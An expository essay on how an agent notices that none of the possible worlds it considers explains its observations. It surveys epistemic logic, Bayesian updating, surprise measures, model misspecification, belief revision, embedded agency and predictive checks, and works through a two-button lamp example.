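# Prediction errors as a trigger for seeking information: how an agent detects that no world it considers possible explains an observation, and how it chooses evidence to tell worlds apart

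## Possible worlds, predictions and prediction errors

An agent with incomplete information can list the ways the world might be, work out what it should observe in each case, and compare those predictions with what it does observe. A prediction error is a mismatch between a prediction and an observation. Small errors are routine, and the agent usually responds by shifting belief towards the worlds whose predictions were more accurate. Sometimes, though, the predictions for every world on the list are poor. Shifting belief among those worlds then only favours the least inaccurate one, so the agent has a reason to look for a world it had not thought of, and for evidence that would tell the new candidates apart. Logicians, statisticians, psychologists and AI researchers have each studied parts of this process, mostly using different terms.

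### Accessible worlds

A possible world is a complete way things might be. It is accessible to an agent if the agent's information does not rule it out. *Epistemic Logic*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic*, illustrates this with a crime whose suspects are the gardener, the butler and the cook. A credible witness reports that the gardener was out of town, which rules out the worlds in which the gardener did it. In this framework an agent knows whatever holds in every accessible world, so the investigator now knows that the gardener is innocent. Whatever holds in at least one accessible world might be true for all the agent knows, so the butler might still be guilty.

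On this account, an agent learns by deleting possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) gives the exact rule for a trustworthy announcement that some sentence F is true: delete the worlds where F is false and leave everything else as it was. The muddy children puzzle is an example. Each of three children may be clean or muddy, which gives eight possible worlds, and each child can see the others' faces but not their own. Their mother announces that at least one of them is muddy, which leaves seven worlds. She asks whether anyone knows the state of their own face, and all three say no. That deletes the three worlds with a single muddy child, because such a child would have seen two clean faces and known, so four worlds remain. She asks again and two children say yes, which deletes the world with three muddy faces and leaves three. The rule never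 adds worlds, so a world missing at the start stays missing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), which credits the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka with first setting out the possible-worlds account of knowledge in 1962, describes this limitation. In its example, Zoe can hear a yard but not see it. She cares whether there is a hen in it and whether there is a dog, which makes four possible worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks, so when Zoe hears clucking, two worlds remain accessible, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. Standard models of this kind assume that the propositions chosen at the outset are the only ones. If the yard also holds a fox, none of Zoe's worlds includes it, and ruling out worlds by listening cannot add one that does.

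An agent that has only knowledge cannot exclude the actual world in this way. Whatever an agent knows is true, so the actual world is compatible with all of it and always counts as accessible. Real agents also rely on assumptions, some of them false, so it is more useful to work with the *world set*, which contains all the worlds the agent currently treats as accessible, each with its predictions. Zoe's world set never included the fox, although nothing she heard ruled it out.

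### A box with two buttons

For example, suppose a box has two buttons, A and B, and a lamp. Pressing a button sometimes lights the lamp. The agent considers two worlds possible, and neither matches the actual box.

| | Chance that A lights the lamp | Chance that B lights the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| World 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual box | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The agent cannot see the last row. A world in the logician's full sense would settle what the lamp does on every single press. These worlds settle only the chances, so a press deletes neither of them; it shifts weight from one to the other. The agent starts with a probability of one half for each world and updates by Bayes' rule:

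$$P(w \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{v} P(o \mid v)\,P(v)}$$

Here *w* is a world, *o* is the observation, and the sum runs over every world *v* in the set. In words: multiply each world's weight by the probability that world gave to what happened, then divide by the total so that the weights again add up to one. Deletion is the special case in which a world gave the observation probability zero. (If every world gave it zero, the total is zero and the rule has no answer.)

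With two worlds it is easier to work with odds, the ratio of one weight to the other, because the total cancels. Each time A lights the lamp, the odds on world 1 are multiplied by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each time it fails, they are divided by 4. The odds therefore depend only on how many more lights than failures there have been. Three more lights than failures make the odds 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.985 for world 1. Five presses are enough to reach these odds if four light the lamp and one fails, which is what the actual box produces on average.

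### Surprise and Bayesian surprise

In information theory, the surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent had given it. Surprise is measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. Before the first press of A, the agent's probability that the lamp will light is the weighted average of the probabilities under its two worlds, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the lamp lights, the surprise is 1 bit. An event the agent had given a probability of one in 1,024 would have a surprise of 10 bits, and an event it was certain of would have none.

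This is one of 18 definitions of surprise that Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) collected from neuroscience and neighbouring fields in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*. They call it Shannon surprise and class it with the measures of mismatch between a prediction and an observation. Another group of definitions measures how much the agent's beliefs change. The best known of these is Bayesian surprise, which Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the beliefs after an observation and the beliefs before it. It is the average of log₂(new weight/old weight) across the worlds, with each world counted in proportion to its new weight. The first light on A moves the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, so the Bayesian surprise is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits.

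Papers differ on the direction of the divergence, so their numbers may not be directly comparable. Modirshanechi and colleagues average with the old weights, which gives 0.32 bits for the same press. In their version, if the agent assumes that the environment is not changing, Bayesian surprise equals the average surprise under the individual worlds minus the surprise under the agent's mixture of them. For the first light on A, that is 1.32 − 1 = 0.32 bits. Bayesian surprise therefore depends on disagreement between the worlds, and it is zero when they all give the observation the same probability.

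Button B is such a case. Both worlds give a light on B a probability of 0.5, so the first light on B brings 1 bit of surprise, as A did, but no Bayesian surprise. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses another example, television static, as the "snow-screen paradox". Any particular frame of random dots is extremely improbable, so its surprise is very high, but after the first moments the frames stop changing what a viewer believes.

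Itti and Baldi count this as a strength of their measure. If data are very improbable under a hypothesis and equally improbable under its only rival, an outlier detector would direct attention to them. Itti and Baldi call that a false positive, because the data do not help to decide between the two hypotheses. Their argument holds as long as one of the two is true. But if both may be false, the data deserve attention, because an agent whose list of hypotheses is inadequate should expect to meet data that are improbable under every hypothesis on it. Bayesian surprise over that list can stay at zero throughout. Ordinary surprise is high for such data, but it is also high for static, and it is 1 bit for every toss of a coin that the agent correctly believes to be fair. A high value is therefore at most a reason to look closer.

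### Not knowing which world, and not having the world

The agent with the box does not know which of its worlds is better, but pressing A soon settles that. The agent also does not know that none of its worlds is right about B. Statisticians' names for these two situations go back to a 1994 book by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. In an *M-closed* problem, the process that generates the data is one of the models on the list, although nobody knows which (as restated in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, 2017). In an *M-open* problem, the process is not on the list and nobody can write it down. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) lists the usual obstacles to writing it down, including conceptual difficulty, heavy computation and lack of time. In an intermediate case, *M-complete*, the analyst can describe a fuller model but leaves it off the working list. Many writers now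 use "M-open" for any problem where the true process is not on the list.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters gives exactly the distribution the data came from, and *misspecified* otherwise. Jewson grants that almost every model in practical use is misspecified by this standard. For an agent that has to act, it is more helpful to use a looser standard and call a world set misspecified if it contains no adequate description of the process producing the observations. What counts as adequate depends on what the agent intends to do. For example, World 1 is as useful as the true description to an agent that will only ever press A.

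*Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) calls the M-closed assumption often strongly unrealistic, because nobody can be sure that the true model is among the candidates and because in many settings there are infinitely many models to consider. Having infinitely many models makes the averaging hard, but it has little to do with whether the true model is among them. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of agents, gives a deeper reason. An agent is part of its environment, so an exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent, which the agent cannot hold within itself. If so, an agent should normally expect to be in the M-open case, and the practical question is how much it matters that the true world is missing from its candidates.

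Bayes' rule doesn't help with that question, because it divides out the measure of how badly the whole set of worlds predicted the observation. If every world gave the observation a probability of one in a million instead of one half, the numerators and the denominator would shrink by the same factor, and the new weights would be identical. The denominator is the probability the agent gave to the observation, and its negative logarithm is the surprise. The weights sum to one before and after the update, so whatever the evidence, the agent is in effect certain that the true world is in the set. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), a paper about a program that searches for scientific models by experiment, starts from the fact that Bayes' rule moves probability between the models already in the class, and something else has to enlarge the class.

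The agent still grows more confident. Jewson reports that, with enough data and under regularity conditions, the weights gather around the model with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. Here the divergence is the average extra surprise per observation from predicting with the model instead of the true chances. On button A, the divergence is zero for world 1 and 1.2 bits per press for world 2. The odds on world 1 therefore double 1.2 times per press on average, which is six doublings, or 64 to 1, in five presses. On button B, the two worlds are wrong by the same amount, so no run of results there, however lopsided, moves the odds. The agent ends up nearly certain of a world that is wrong about button B. More data will not generally fix this. Jewson notes that the influence of poorly chosen starting weights fades as observations accumulate, while the effect of a misspecified model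 usually remains.

The rule still limits how much worse the agent can predict than any world on its list, even if none of those worlds is true. MIRI's essay treats the worlds as experts and the weights as the agent's trust in each. The agent's probability for any sequence of observations is at least a world's starting weight times the probability that world gave to the sequence. The agent's total surprise can therefore exceed that world's by at most minus the logarithm of the starting weight. For the box, this limit is 1 bit over any number of presses. The guarantee covers little beyond how well the agent predicts compared with the worlds on its list. MIRI warns that without a true world on the list, the weights may swing back and forth forever, stated probabilities may not match actual frequencies, and conclusions about hidden variables or causes may be wrong.

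*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes a way of updating the weights that settles on a single model if the true one is available and otherwise keeps the weight spread over several, in the mixture that predicts best. This removes the false confidence, but it would help little with the box, because every mixture of worlds 1 and 2 still gives B a chance of 0.5.

To do better, an agent must take several steps, roughly in this order. It defines what would count as a failure of its whole set of possible worlds and tests for it. If the set fails, the agent looks for the cause and decides whether an investigation is worth the effort. It then adds worlds that could have produced the observation. One surprising outcome can have several explanations, and *EvoBelief* (2026), a design for self-improving AI agents, allows for this by keeping rival hypotheses under consideration. The agent's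 last step is therefore to choose evidence that tells the explanations apart.

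## When an observation rules out every world

Suppose the lamp on the box comes on while nobody is touching either button. In Worlds 1 and 2 the lamp lights only when a button is pressed, so both give this observation a probability of zero. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, call evidence *inexplicable* when no model the agent considers possible could have produced it, which here means that every world in the agent's set gives it probability zero. An inexplicable observation is the clearest sign that a set of worlds has failed, because the agent doesn't have to judge how bad a prediction must be to count as a failure. The usual ways of learning also give no usable answer in this case.

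### Why the usual rules fail

When an observation rules out every world the agent considers possible, the total that Bayes' rule divides by is zero, so each new weight is 0/0. Multiplying both sides by that total gives "new weight × 0 = 0", which is true for any weights. The agent knows it was wrong, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine what it should believe next.

Deleting worlds, the method of epistemic logic, does give an answer, but a useless one. The dog in Zoe's example never barks, so if she hears barking, she has to delete all four of her worlds. Zoe believes whatever holds in every accessible world, and once there are none, no accessible world can be a counterexample to anything. She therefore believes that the yard holds a hen and also that it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic epistemic logic gives the general result for an agent *a* who believes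 a sentence *p* and then hears a truthful announcement that *p* is false:

$$[a]p \to [\neg p!][a]F$$

Here [a] means "*a* believes that", [¬p!] means "after the announcement that *p* is false", and *F* can be any sentence. This is a serious defect in a theory of learning, because people receive information that contradicts their beliefs every day.

An observation can have probability zero in every world without ruling them all out. If the agent measures the lamp's brightness on a continuous scale, every exact reading has probability zero in every world, even a correct one. According to *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025), this happens so often in Bayesian practice that textbooks give a separate formula for it, though this extension of Bayes' rule is ambiguous. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) describes a general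 method that replaces the exact reading with a small range around it that has positive probability, then lets the range shrink. The analyst has to specify which ranges to use. A brightness reading rules out every world only if every world gives probability zero to some range around it.

### Worlds ranked in advance

An agent can avoid running out of possible worlds by keeping some in reserve. Logicians who study belief revision, a field that began with a 1985 paper by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, model this by ranking worlds from more to less plausible. Grove pictured the worlds on concentric spheres, with the most plausible on the innermost one. The agent believes whatever holds in all the innermost worlds. If evidence rules out all of those, the agent moves out to the nearest sphere that still has a world on it. If Zoe had kept a world containing a fox on an outer sphere, the barking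 would have left her with that world.

In *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, Bolander and Grosinger use the example of Hanna, who is looking at a sugar dispenser that contains salt. She ranks the sugar world above the salt world, so she believes that the dispenser contains sugar firmly enough to pour some into her coffee. She does not know it, because the salt world is still accessible. Tasting the contents removes the sugar world and leaves the salt world as the most plausible. Bolander and Grosinger require every non-empty set of comparable worlds to have a most plausible member, so Hanna's beliefs stay consistent as long as one world remains. If a robot tells her that the dispenser contains salt, the ranking also lets her treat the report with some caution, because she can move the salt world above the sugar world without deleting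 either.

A ranking has no numbers in it. A *conditional probability system* supplies them, with a separate probability distribution for every non-empty set of worlds to which the evidence might narrow things down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* associates this extension of conditioning with Popper, Rényi and de Finetti and connects it with belief revision. Write P(G | E) for the probability of G once the agent has learned E. Two conditions keep the distributions consistent with one another:

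$$P(E \mid E) = 1$$

$$P(G \mid E) = P(G \mid F) \times P(F \mid E) \quad \text{whenever } G \subseteq F \subseteq E \text{ and } F \text{ is not empty}$$

The first condition makes the agent accept its evidence. When P(F | E) is above zero, dividing both sides of the second condition by it gives Bayes' rule. When P(F | E) is zero, both sides are zero whatever P(G | F) is, so the old beliefs do not determine the new ones and the system must already contain them.

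Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, prove that any such system amounts to an ordered list of distributions. The agent applies Bayes' rule to the first distribution on the list that gives the evidence a positive probability. In their coin-toss example, the first distribution gives heads and tails a half each. The second is for a coin that lands on its edge, with 7/8 for one edge and 1/8 for another that has worn thin. The third is for a coin that lands on one of two marked spots, with a half for each. Suppose the agent learns that the coin landed on the thin edge or on either of the marked spots. The first distribution gives this evidence zero probability, so the agent moves to the second and becomes certain of the thin edge. It does not consider the third, although the third gives the evidence eight times the probability that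 the second does.

### The cobra bounty

Halpern and colleagues apply a conditional probability system to a story from colonial India. A governor offered a bounty for dead cobras, local people bred cobras to collect it, some escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. In the formal version, the snake population starts at level 1, falls by 1 if people hunt snakes, and rises by 2 if people breed them. The governor loses 2 units of utility for each level of the population and 1 more if people hunt for a bounty. In the true model, a bounty leads to both hunting and breeding, but the governor is certain of a model in which breeding plays no part.

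| | Governor's model | True model |
|---|---|---|
| No bounty | Population 1, utility −2 | Population 1, utility −2 |
| Bounty | Population 0, utility −1 | Population 2, utility −5 |

Because the governor is certain of his model, he sees no value in experimenting. He expects −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he offers the bounty, and gets −5. His model assigned probability zero to a population of 2, so he can't condition on it. But the conditional probability system assigns the true model probability one given any evidence that rules out his model and allows the true one. He therefore adopts the true model, withdraws the bounty, and gets −2 from then on. If he had never offered a bounty, both models would have predicted the outcome correctly, and he would have had no reason to change his mind.

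The governor recovers because the system already included a model with snake breeding. Halpern and colleagues treat beliefs of this kind as the analyst's description of how he will react, so he need not have had that model in mind or foreseen his reaction. The system therefore describes what he ends up believing. It does not explain how someone who has never thought of snake breeding comes to think of it, which is the separate task of inventing a world that nobody had ranked.

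### Changing theory before the probability reaches zero

Few failures are as clear as the governor's. Suppose button B fails 20 times in a row. The chance of this is about one in a million in both World 1 and World 2, but about 12% on the actual box. Because one in a million is not zero, the agent doesn't treat the failures as inexplicable and goes on expecting B to work half the time.

Halpern and colleagues give an example of an agent who goes wrong forever without observing anything her models rule out. She repeatedly chooses left or right. In one of her models, right pays off 75% of the time and left 50%, and in the other these figures are swapped. In reality, each pays off 50% of the time. If she keeps choosing right, the results fit the second model, so she comes to prefer left. Left then also pays off 50% of the time, which fits the first model, so she switches back to right. Every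 result is possible in both models, so she never uses her backup beliefs.

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010 working paper, published in 2012) lets the agent give up on a theory earlier. The agent has a threshold between 0 and 1 and a *prior over priors*, a set of weights on rival theories, each of which assigns probabilities to everything that might happen. The procedure, which Ortoleva calls the Hypothesis Testing model, runs as follows.

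1. Adopt the theory with the most weight and use it alone.
2. When information arrives, look up the probability that this theory gave to it.
3. If the probability is above the threshold, keep the theory and update it by Bayes' rule.
4. If it is at or below the threshold, go back to the original weights on the theories and update those by Bayes' rule. Then adopt the theory that now has the most weight, and update it on the same information.

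Suppose the agent has two theories about the box. The even-chance theory, like worlds 1 and 2, gives B a 0.5 chance of lighting the lamp and has a starting weight of 0.95. The weak-button theory gives B a 0.1 chance and has a starting weight of 0.05. The agent starts with the even-chance theory and keeps it until the probability of the results under that theory falls below a threshold of 0.01. After six failures in a row, that probability is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the agent still expects B to work half the time. After seven, it is 1/128, or about 0.0078, so the agent compares the two theories by multiplying each starting weight by the probability of seven failures under that theory. The result is 0.95 × 0.0078 = 0.0074 for the even-chance theory and 0.05 × 0.478 = 0.0239 for the weak-button theory. Dividing by the total gives the weak-button theory 76%. The agent adopts it, and its forecast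 for the next press drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

An ordinary Bayesian with the same two theories would average them. Its forecast would start at 0.48 and fall to 0.24 after six failures and 0.19 after seven. Ortoleva's agent is slower to react and then overshoots. Ortoleva intends this to describe real behaviour, citing evidence that people overreact to unexpected and dramatic news, and gives the example of an investor who discards an economic model after a financial crisis that was very unlikely under that model. Working with one theory at a time is also practical, because estimating a model takes effort and an agent may reasonably put off estimating the others until the current one does badly.

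Dominiak and colleagues show that every conditional probability system is a special case of Ortoleva's model with a threshold of zero. The converse is false because Ortoleva's agent takes account of how well each theory fits the observation. Suppose the three coin distributions have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the coin lands on the thin edge or a marked spot. The edge distribution scores 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24 and the marked-spot distribution scores 1/6 × 1 = 1/6, so the agent concludes that the coin is on a marked spot. This seems the better rule for explaining an anomaly, because a fixed order can commit the agent to a poor explanation just because it came earlier in the list.

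### The cost in consistency

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if learning that something is true never reverses its preference between two options that differ only in the case where that thing is true. An agent that sets Bayes' rule aside can violate this requirement. Ortoleva replaces it with Dynamic Coherence, which applies when pieces of information form a cycle. If learning A would make the agent certain of B, learning B would make it certain of C, and learning C would make it certain of A, then its preferences must be the same after learning A as after learning C. Ortoleva proves that an agent satisfying this and some standard conditions behaves as the model describes, and that the threshold can be zero exactly when the agent is also dynamically consistent. An agent can therefore change theory after an inexplicable observation and remain dynamically consistent, but not if it also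 changes theory after observations that were merely improbable.

A bookmaker can profit from the inconsistency. Before the agent presses B for the first time, the bookmaker sells it a $50 ticket that pays $100 if the eighth press lights the lamp. The bookmaker will refund the $50 unless the first seven presses all fail. This price is fair under the even-chance theory. If seven presses do fail, the agent changes theory, decides that the ticket is worth $10, and sells it back for that amount. It has lost $40 whatever the eighth press does. A side bet spreads the loss over the other outcomes. At the start, the agent also bets 31.25 cents (1/128 of $40) at odds of 127 to 1 that the first seven presses will all fail, which is also fair under the even-chance theory. With both bets, the agent loses 31.25 cents in every case. A set of bets that are each acceptable when offered but together guarantee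 a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, replies that the sum is small, and proves that it has to be. The sure loss cannot exceed the probability, by the agent's initial beliefs, that it will ever depart from Bayes' rule, multiplied by the most it stands to win or lose on bets it makes after a departure. In Weinstein's example, an agent that expects to change theory 5% of the time, and can lose at most $100 afterwards, risks a sure loss of at most $5. For the agent with the box, if betting ends with the eighth press, the limit is 1/128 of $90, or 70 cents. (It stands to lose $90 on selling the ticket for $10 if the lamp then lights.)

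The result depends on departures being rare, and Weinstein objects that Ortoleva's threshold does not keep them rare. Under the even-chance theory, every specific series of seven results has a probability of 1/128, including an ordinary one with four failures and three lights. Every series of seven therefore falls below the threshold and makes the agent reconsider its weights. With only two theories this does no harm, because the weak-button theory wins after only one of the 128 series. But an agent that already had a theory for each series could change its mind every time.

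Weinstein's own proposal gives the agent a fixed budget of probability, say 5%, for results that would make it change theory. When the agent begins to suspect a pattern, it specifies which future results would make it switch, and deducts their probability under its current theory from the budget. For instance, after seeing a coin alternate between heads and tails for ten tosses, the agent might resolve to give up the fair-coin theory if the next ten alternate too. That has a probability of 1 in 1,024 if the coin is fair, so it uses up about 0.1 percentage points of the budget. The agent only has to track these deductions for the events that actually happen, without knowing in advance what it would do after every possible sequence.

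### Giving every world some probability

One objection to these repairs is that a rational agent should perhaps give some probability to everything that could happen, and would then never meet an observation it couldn't explain. Halpern and colleagues accept that an agent who gives weight to every possible model is never surprised in this sense and doesn't need the repairs. But the number of possible models in their framework is finite, because the analyst has fixed the variables and their values beforehand.

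Weinstein applies the advice to a coin. An agent that is certain the coin is fair will still expect heads half the time after 100 heads in a row. It can fix this by allowing for every possible bias. But then a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails will convince it that the tosses are independent and the chance of heads is one half, so it must also allow for alternation, and for every other pattern that might ever change its mind. Weinstein compares this to making a chess player settle on a complete strategy before the first move.

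Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, defines the probability of a sequence of observations as the chance that a general-purpose computer's output begins with that sequence when a coin toss determines each bit of its program. Some program prints any given finite sequence, so every finite sequence has a positive probability and none rules out every program. Short programs count for more than long ones. The limit on total surprise from the first section also applies, so over any number of observations, Solomonoff induction accumulates at most about 1,000 bits more surprise than a forecasting program 1,000 bits long.

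So there is a coherent way to avoid ever giving an observation probability zero, but no agent can use it in full, because no program can compute these probabilities exactly. Avoiding zero also doesn't guarantee that the true world is among those the agent considers. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, chooses its actions using Solomonoff-style weights over every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI's own behaviour in that way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that an environment containing a second AIXI agent lies outside the class the first one considers.

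In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that uses Solomonoff's probabilities to predict its own actions and its observations as a single sequence. In their simplest example, each observation copies the action before it. A person would notice this almost immediately, but for some sequences of actions, the agent's probability for the correct next observation never settles at one. These sequences are uncomputable and constructed to make the agent fail, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever produce one itself. They also find a partial fix. Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, because a program may stop printing. Rescaling them to add up to one lets the agent learn any deterministic environment of this kind, but whether this also works in environments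 that involve chance is an open question.

The argument discussed earlier in connection with MIRI, that an agent is part of the world, applies to ordinary agents as well as uncomputable ones. It concerns *realizability*, the assumption that the agent gives the true environment at least some probability from the start. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds another difficulty. Suppose someone wants to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else. Every possible map is wrong, however much detail the mapmaker can store. Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar point in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that an agent can listen to a prediction of what it will do and then do the opposite. Kosoy adds that an agent has to be more complex than the hypotheses it works with, so none of them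 can contain it.

One theoretical remedy for the self-reference is a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. It answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An agent with such an oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think well of this approach, but they and Demski and Garrabrant consider its main weakness to be that it assumes unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help an agent with limited capacity.

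A reader who commented on MIRI's essay doubted the argument about size, which holds that an agent inside its environment must lack an exact model of it, and Demski and Garrabrant themselves allow for an exception. A small agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, which could be quite short to write down, but be able to work out their consequences only roughly. In one sense this agent has an exact model of its world, but it cannot calculate the probability the model gives to the next observation. Until it can, it cannot update on that observation, so the model is of little use for learning by comparing predictions with results.

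Another commenter objected to treating Solomonoff's method as an ideal. They argued that the method amounts to consulting every practical strategy and following the best, which is not itself a practical strategy, and that a strong chess player does not approximate "consult all possible chess players". A third replied that searching every line of play to the end is equally impractical, yet a program that searches a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays decent chess. An ideal can therefore suggest a workable method, but that method's hypotheses may still not include the true world.

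The objection is therefore right only that an agent can avoid giving any observation a probability of zero, for example by adding to its set a world in which anything may happen with some small chance. The true world may still be missing from the set, in which case the agent will make a run of poor predictions, which is harder to notice than an observation it had ruled out.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

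Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor presented *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. It assumes that the agent cannot include the true environment among its hypotheses. The agent may still be able to learn some property of that environment, such as that every other bit in a sequence is 0. Each hypothesis is therefore a set containing all the probability distributions with a given property. The set must be closed and convex, so any mixture of two members is also a member. The agent still spreads weight over many hypotheses, but within each one it plans for the worst distribution.

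For the box, one such hypothesis might be that A lights the lamp with probability 0.8 and that B's probability could be anything. An agent that wants the lamp lit would press A, because in the worst case B never works. No run of results on B could count against this hypothesis, and the agent would not become falsely confident that B works half the time. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that learning agents of this type do better than conventional ones in the worst case. Partial hypotheses can still fail. If the lamp comes on when nobody is at the buttons, and every hypothesis the agent holds rules that out, the agent again has no hypothesis that explains what it observed.

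## Testing whether the whole set has failed

Observations rarely rule out every world. Usually, each world allows for what happened but predicts it poorly, and the agent has to decide how poor is too poor. Suppose it presses button B 12 times and the lamp lights only on the third press. In both of its worlds, B works half the time, so about six lights would be normal. Both worlds give this exact series of results a probability of (1/2)^12, or 1/4,096.

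### Why a low probability is not enough

The simplest test is a limit on surprise. The agent adds up its surprise over a run of observations and rejects its whole set of worlds if the total passes a threshold *c*:

$$-\log_2 P(o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n) > c$$

Here *P* is the agent's own probability for the run, averaged over its worlds. The total for the 12 presses is 12 bits, as it would be for any other series of 12 results, including one in which the lamp lit on six scattered presses and failed on the other six. With a threshold of 10 bits, the agent would reject its worlds at the eleventh press whatever the lamp did.

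An observation's low probability counts against a set of worlds only if some explanation outside the set would have made the observation more probable. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, the winning ticket had a one in a million chance, and nobody concludes from this that the organiser rigged the draw. If the organiser's sister wins, people do become suspicious, because a rigged draw would have made her win far more probable, even though her ticket was as likely as any other to win a fair draw.

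One possible fix is to subtract the surprise that the agent should expect if its worlds are right. The difference is then close to zero for television static, which is about as surprising as a viewer should expect. But the fix fails for button B, because 12 presses always produce the expected 12 bits of surprise, so the difference is zero even if the lamp never lights.

Some systems set a limit on the size of the prediction error instead. Murphy's program, for example, prompts a language model for new scientific models when the error of its current best model is too large. But a noisy process produces large errors even when the model is right. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares an error trigger with its own method, which uses the evidence ratio described below. On problems where the existing class of models was adequate, the error trigger still led to a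 revision in 6.8% of cases, compared with 1.9% for the evidence-ratio method.

### Predictive checks

Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, argues that science needs two kinds of inference, estimation and criticism, and that Bayes' rule cannot do the essential part of the second. The joint probability of a world *w* and the data *y* splits into two factors:

$$P(w, y) = P(w \mid y) \times P(y)$$

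The first factor is the world's weight after seeing the data, which is all that estimation needs. The second is the probability of the data under the whole set of worlds. Bayes' rule divides by this probability to get the new weight, and Box uses it to check whether the whole set has failed.

Estimation alone can leave an investigator confident in a wrong model, as happened to the agent with button B. In Box's example, the best of three models has a probability of 99.8%, but this falls to about 0.1% when a fourth model that the investigator never thought of is added.

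Box's check compares the probability of the actual data with the probabilities of other data the set might have produced:

$$\Pr\{P(y^{\text{rep}}) \le P(y)\}$$

Here *y*^rep is data simulated from the set's predictions, so the formula gives the chance of a result no more probable than the real one. In Box's example, there are ten trials and the model predicts a success rate of about 20%. Three successes give a value of 0.42, which is no cause for concern. Eight successes give 0.0013, which casts doubt on the model, especially its starting assumption about the success rate.

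The result depends on how the agent describes the data. If it applies the check to the exact series of 12 presses, the value is 1, because every series is equally probable. If it applies the check to the number of lights, the totals at least as improbable as one light are 0, 1, 11 and 12, with a combined probability of 26/4,096, or 0.6%. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, add that an overall check gives no hint of what is wrong. They recommend separate checks, each sensitive to one possible fault. For instance, an investigator who suspects that the laboratory's temperature affected the measurements can check whether the model's errors are related to it.

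Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend updating on the data first and then simulating new data from the updated set. The agent chooses a statistic *T*, a number that summarises the data and is large when the fit is poor. It then works out how often the simulated data would give a value at least as large as the real one:

$$\Pr\{T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\}$$

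For the box, *T* could be the number of failures. Presses of B leave the weights of the two worlds unchanged, so each simulated press is like a fair coin toss. Of the 4,096 equally likely series, 13 contain at least 11 failures, so the tail probability is 0.3%.

An agent can detect other faults by using other statistics. If the lamp had alternated between on and off, it would have lit on six of the 12 presses, and the number of failures would have looked normal. But the result would have changed from one press to the next all 11 possible times, which has a probability of 1 in 2,048 in either world.

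Gelman and Shalizi value these checks because they can discredit a model before anyone has a replacement. By the start of the twentieth century, anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury had shown physicists that something in Newtonian physics would have to change, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. Gelman and Shalizi also describe a study of redistricting in US state legislatures. The researchers had assumed that redistricting shifts the bias towards one party by a constant amount. A graph of the data against the fitted model showed that this was wrong. The earlier bias predicted the later bias much better in states that kept their districts than in states that redrew them. The researchers revised the model and found that redistricting mainly reduces bias, whichever party the bias favours.

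The choice of statistic brings in a rival explanation, if only a vague one, so this test doesn't conflict with the lottery argument, in which a low probability means little without a rival. Counting changes makes sense because the lamp might follow a pattern, and a patterned lamp would produce extreme counts more often. If the agent instead checked whether the results matched one particular series picked at random, a match would be very improbable, but equally improbable whether or not its worlds were wrong, so it would not be evidence against them.

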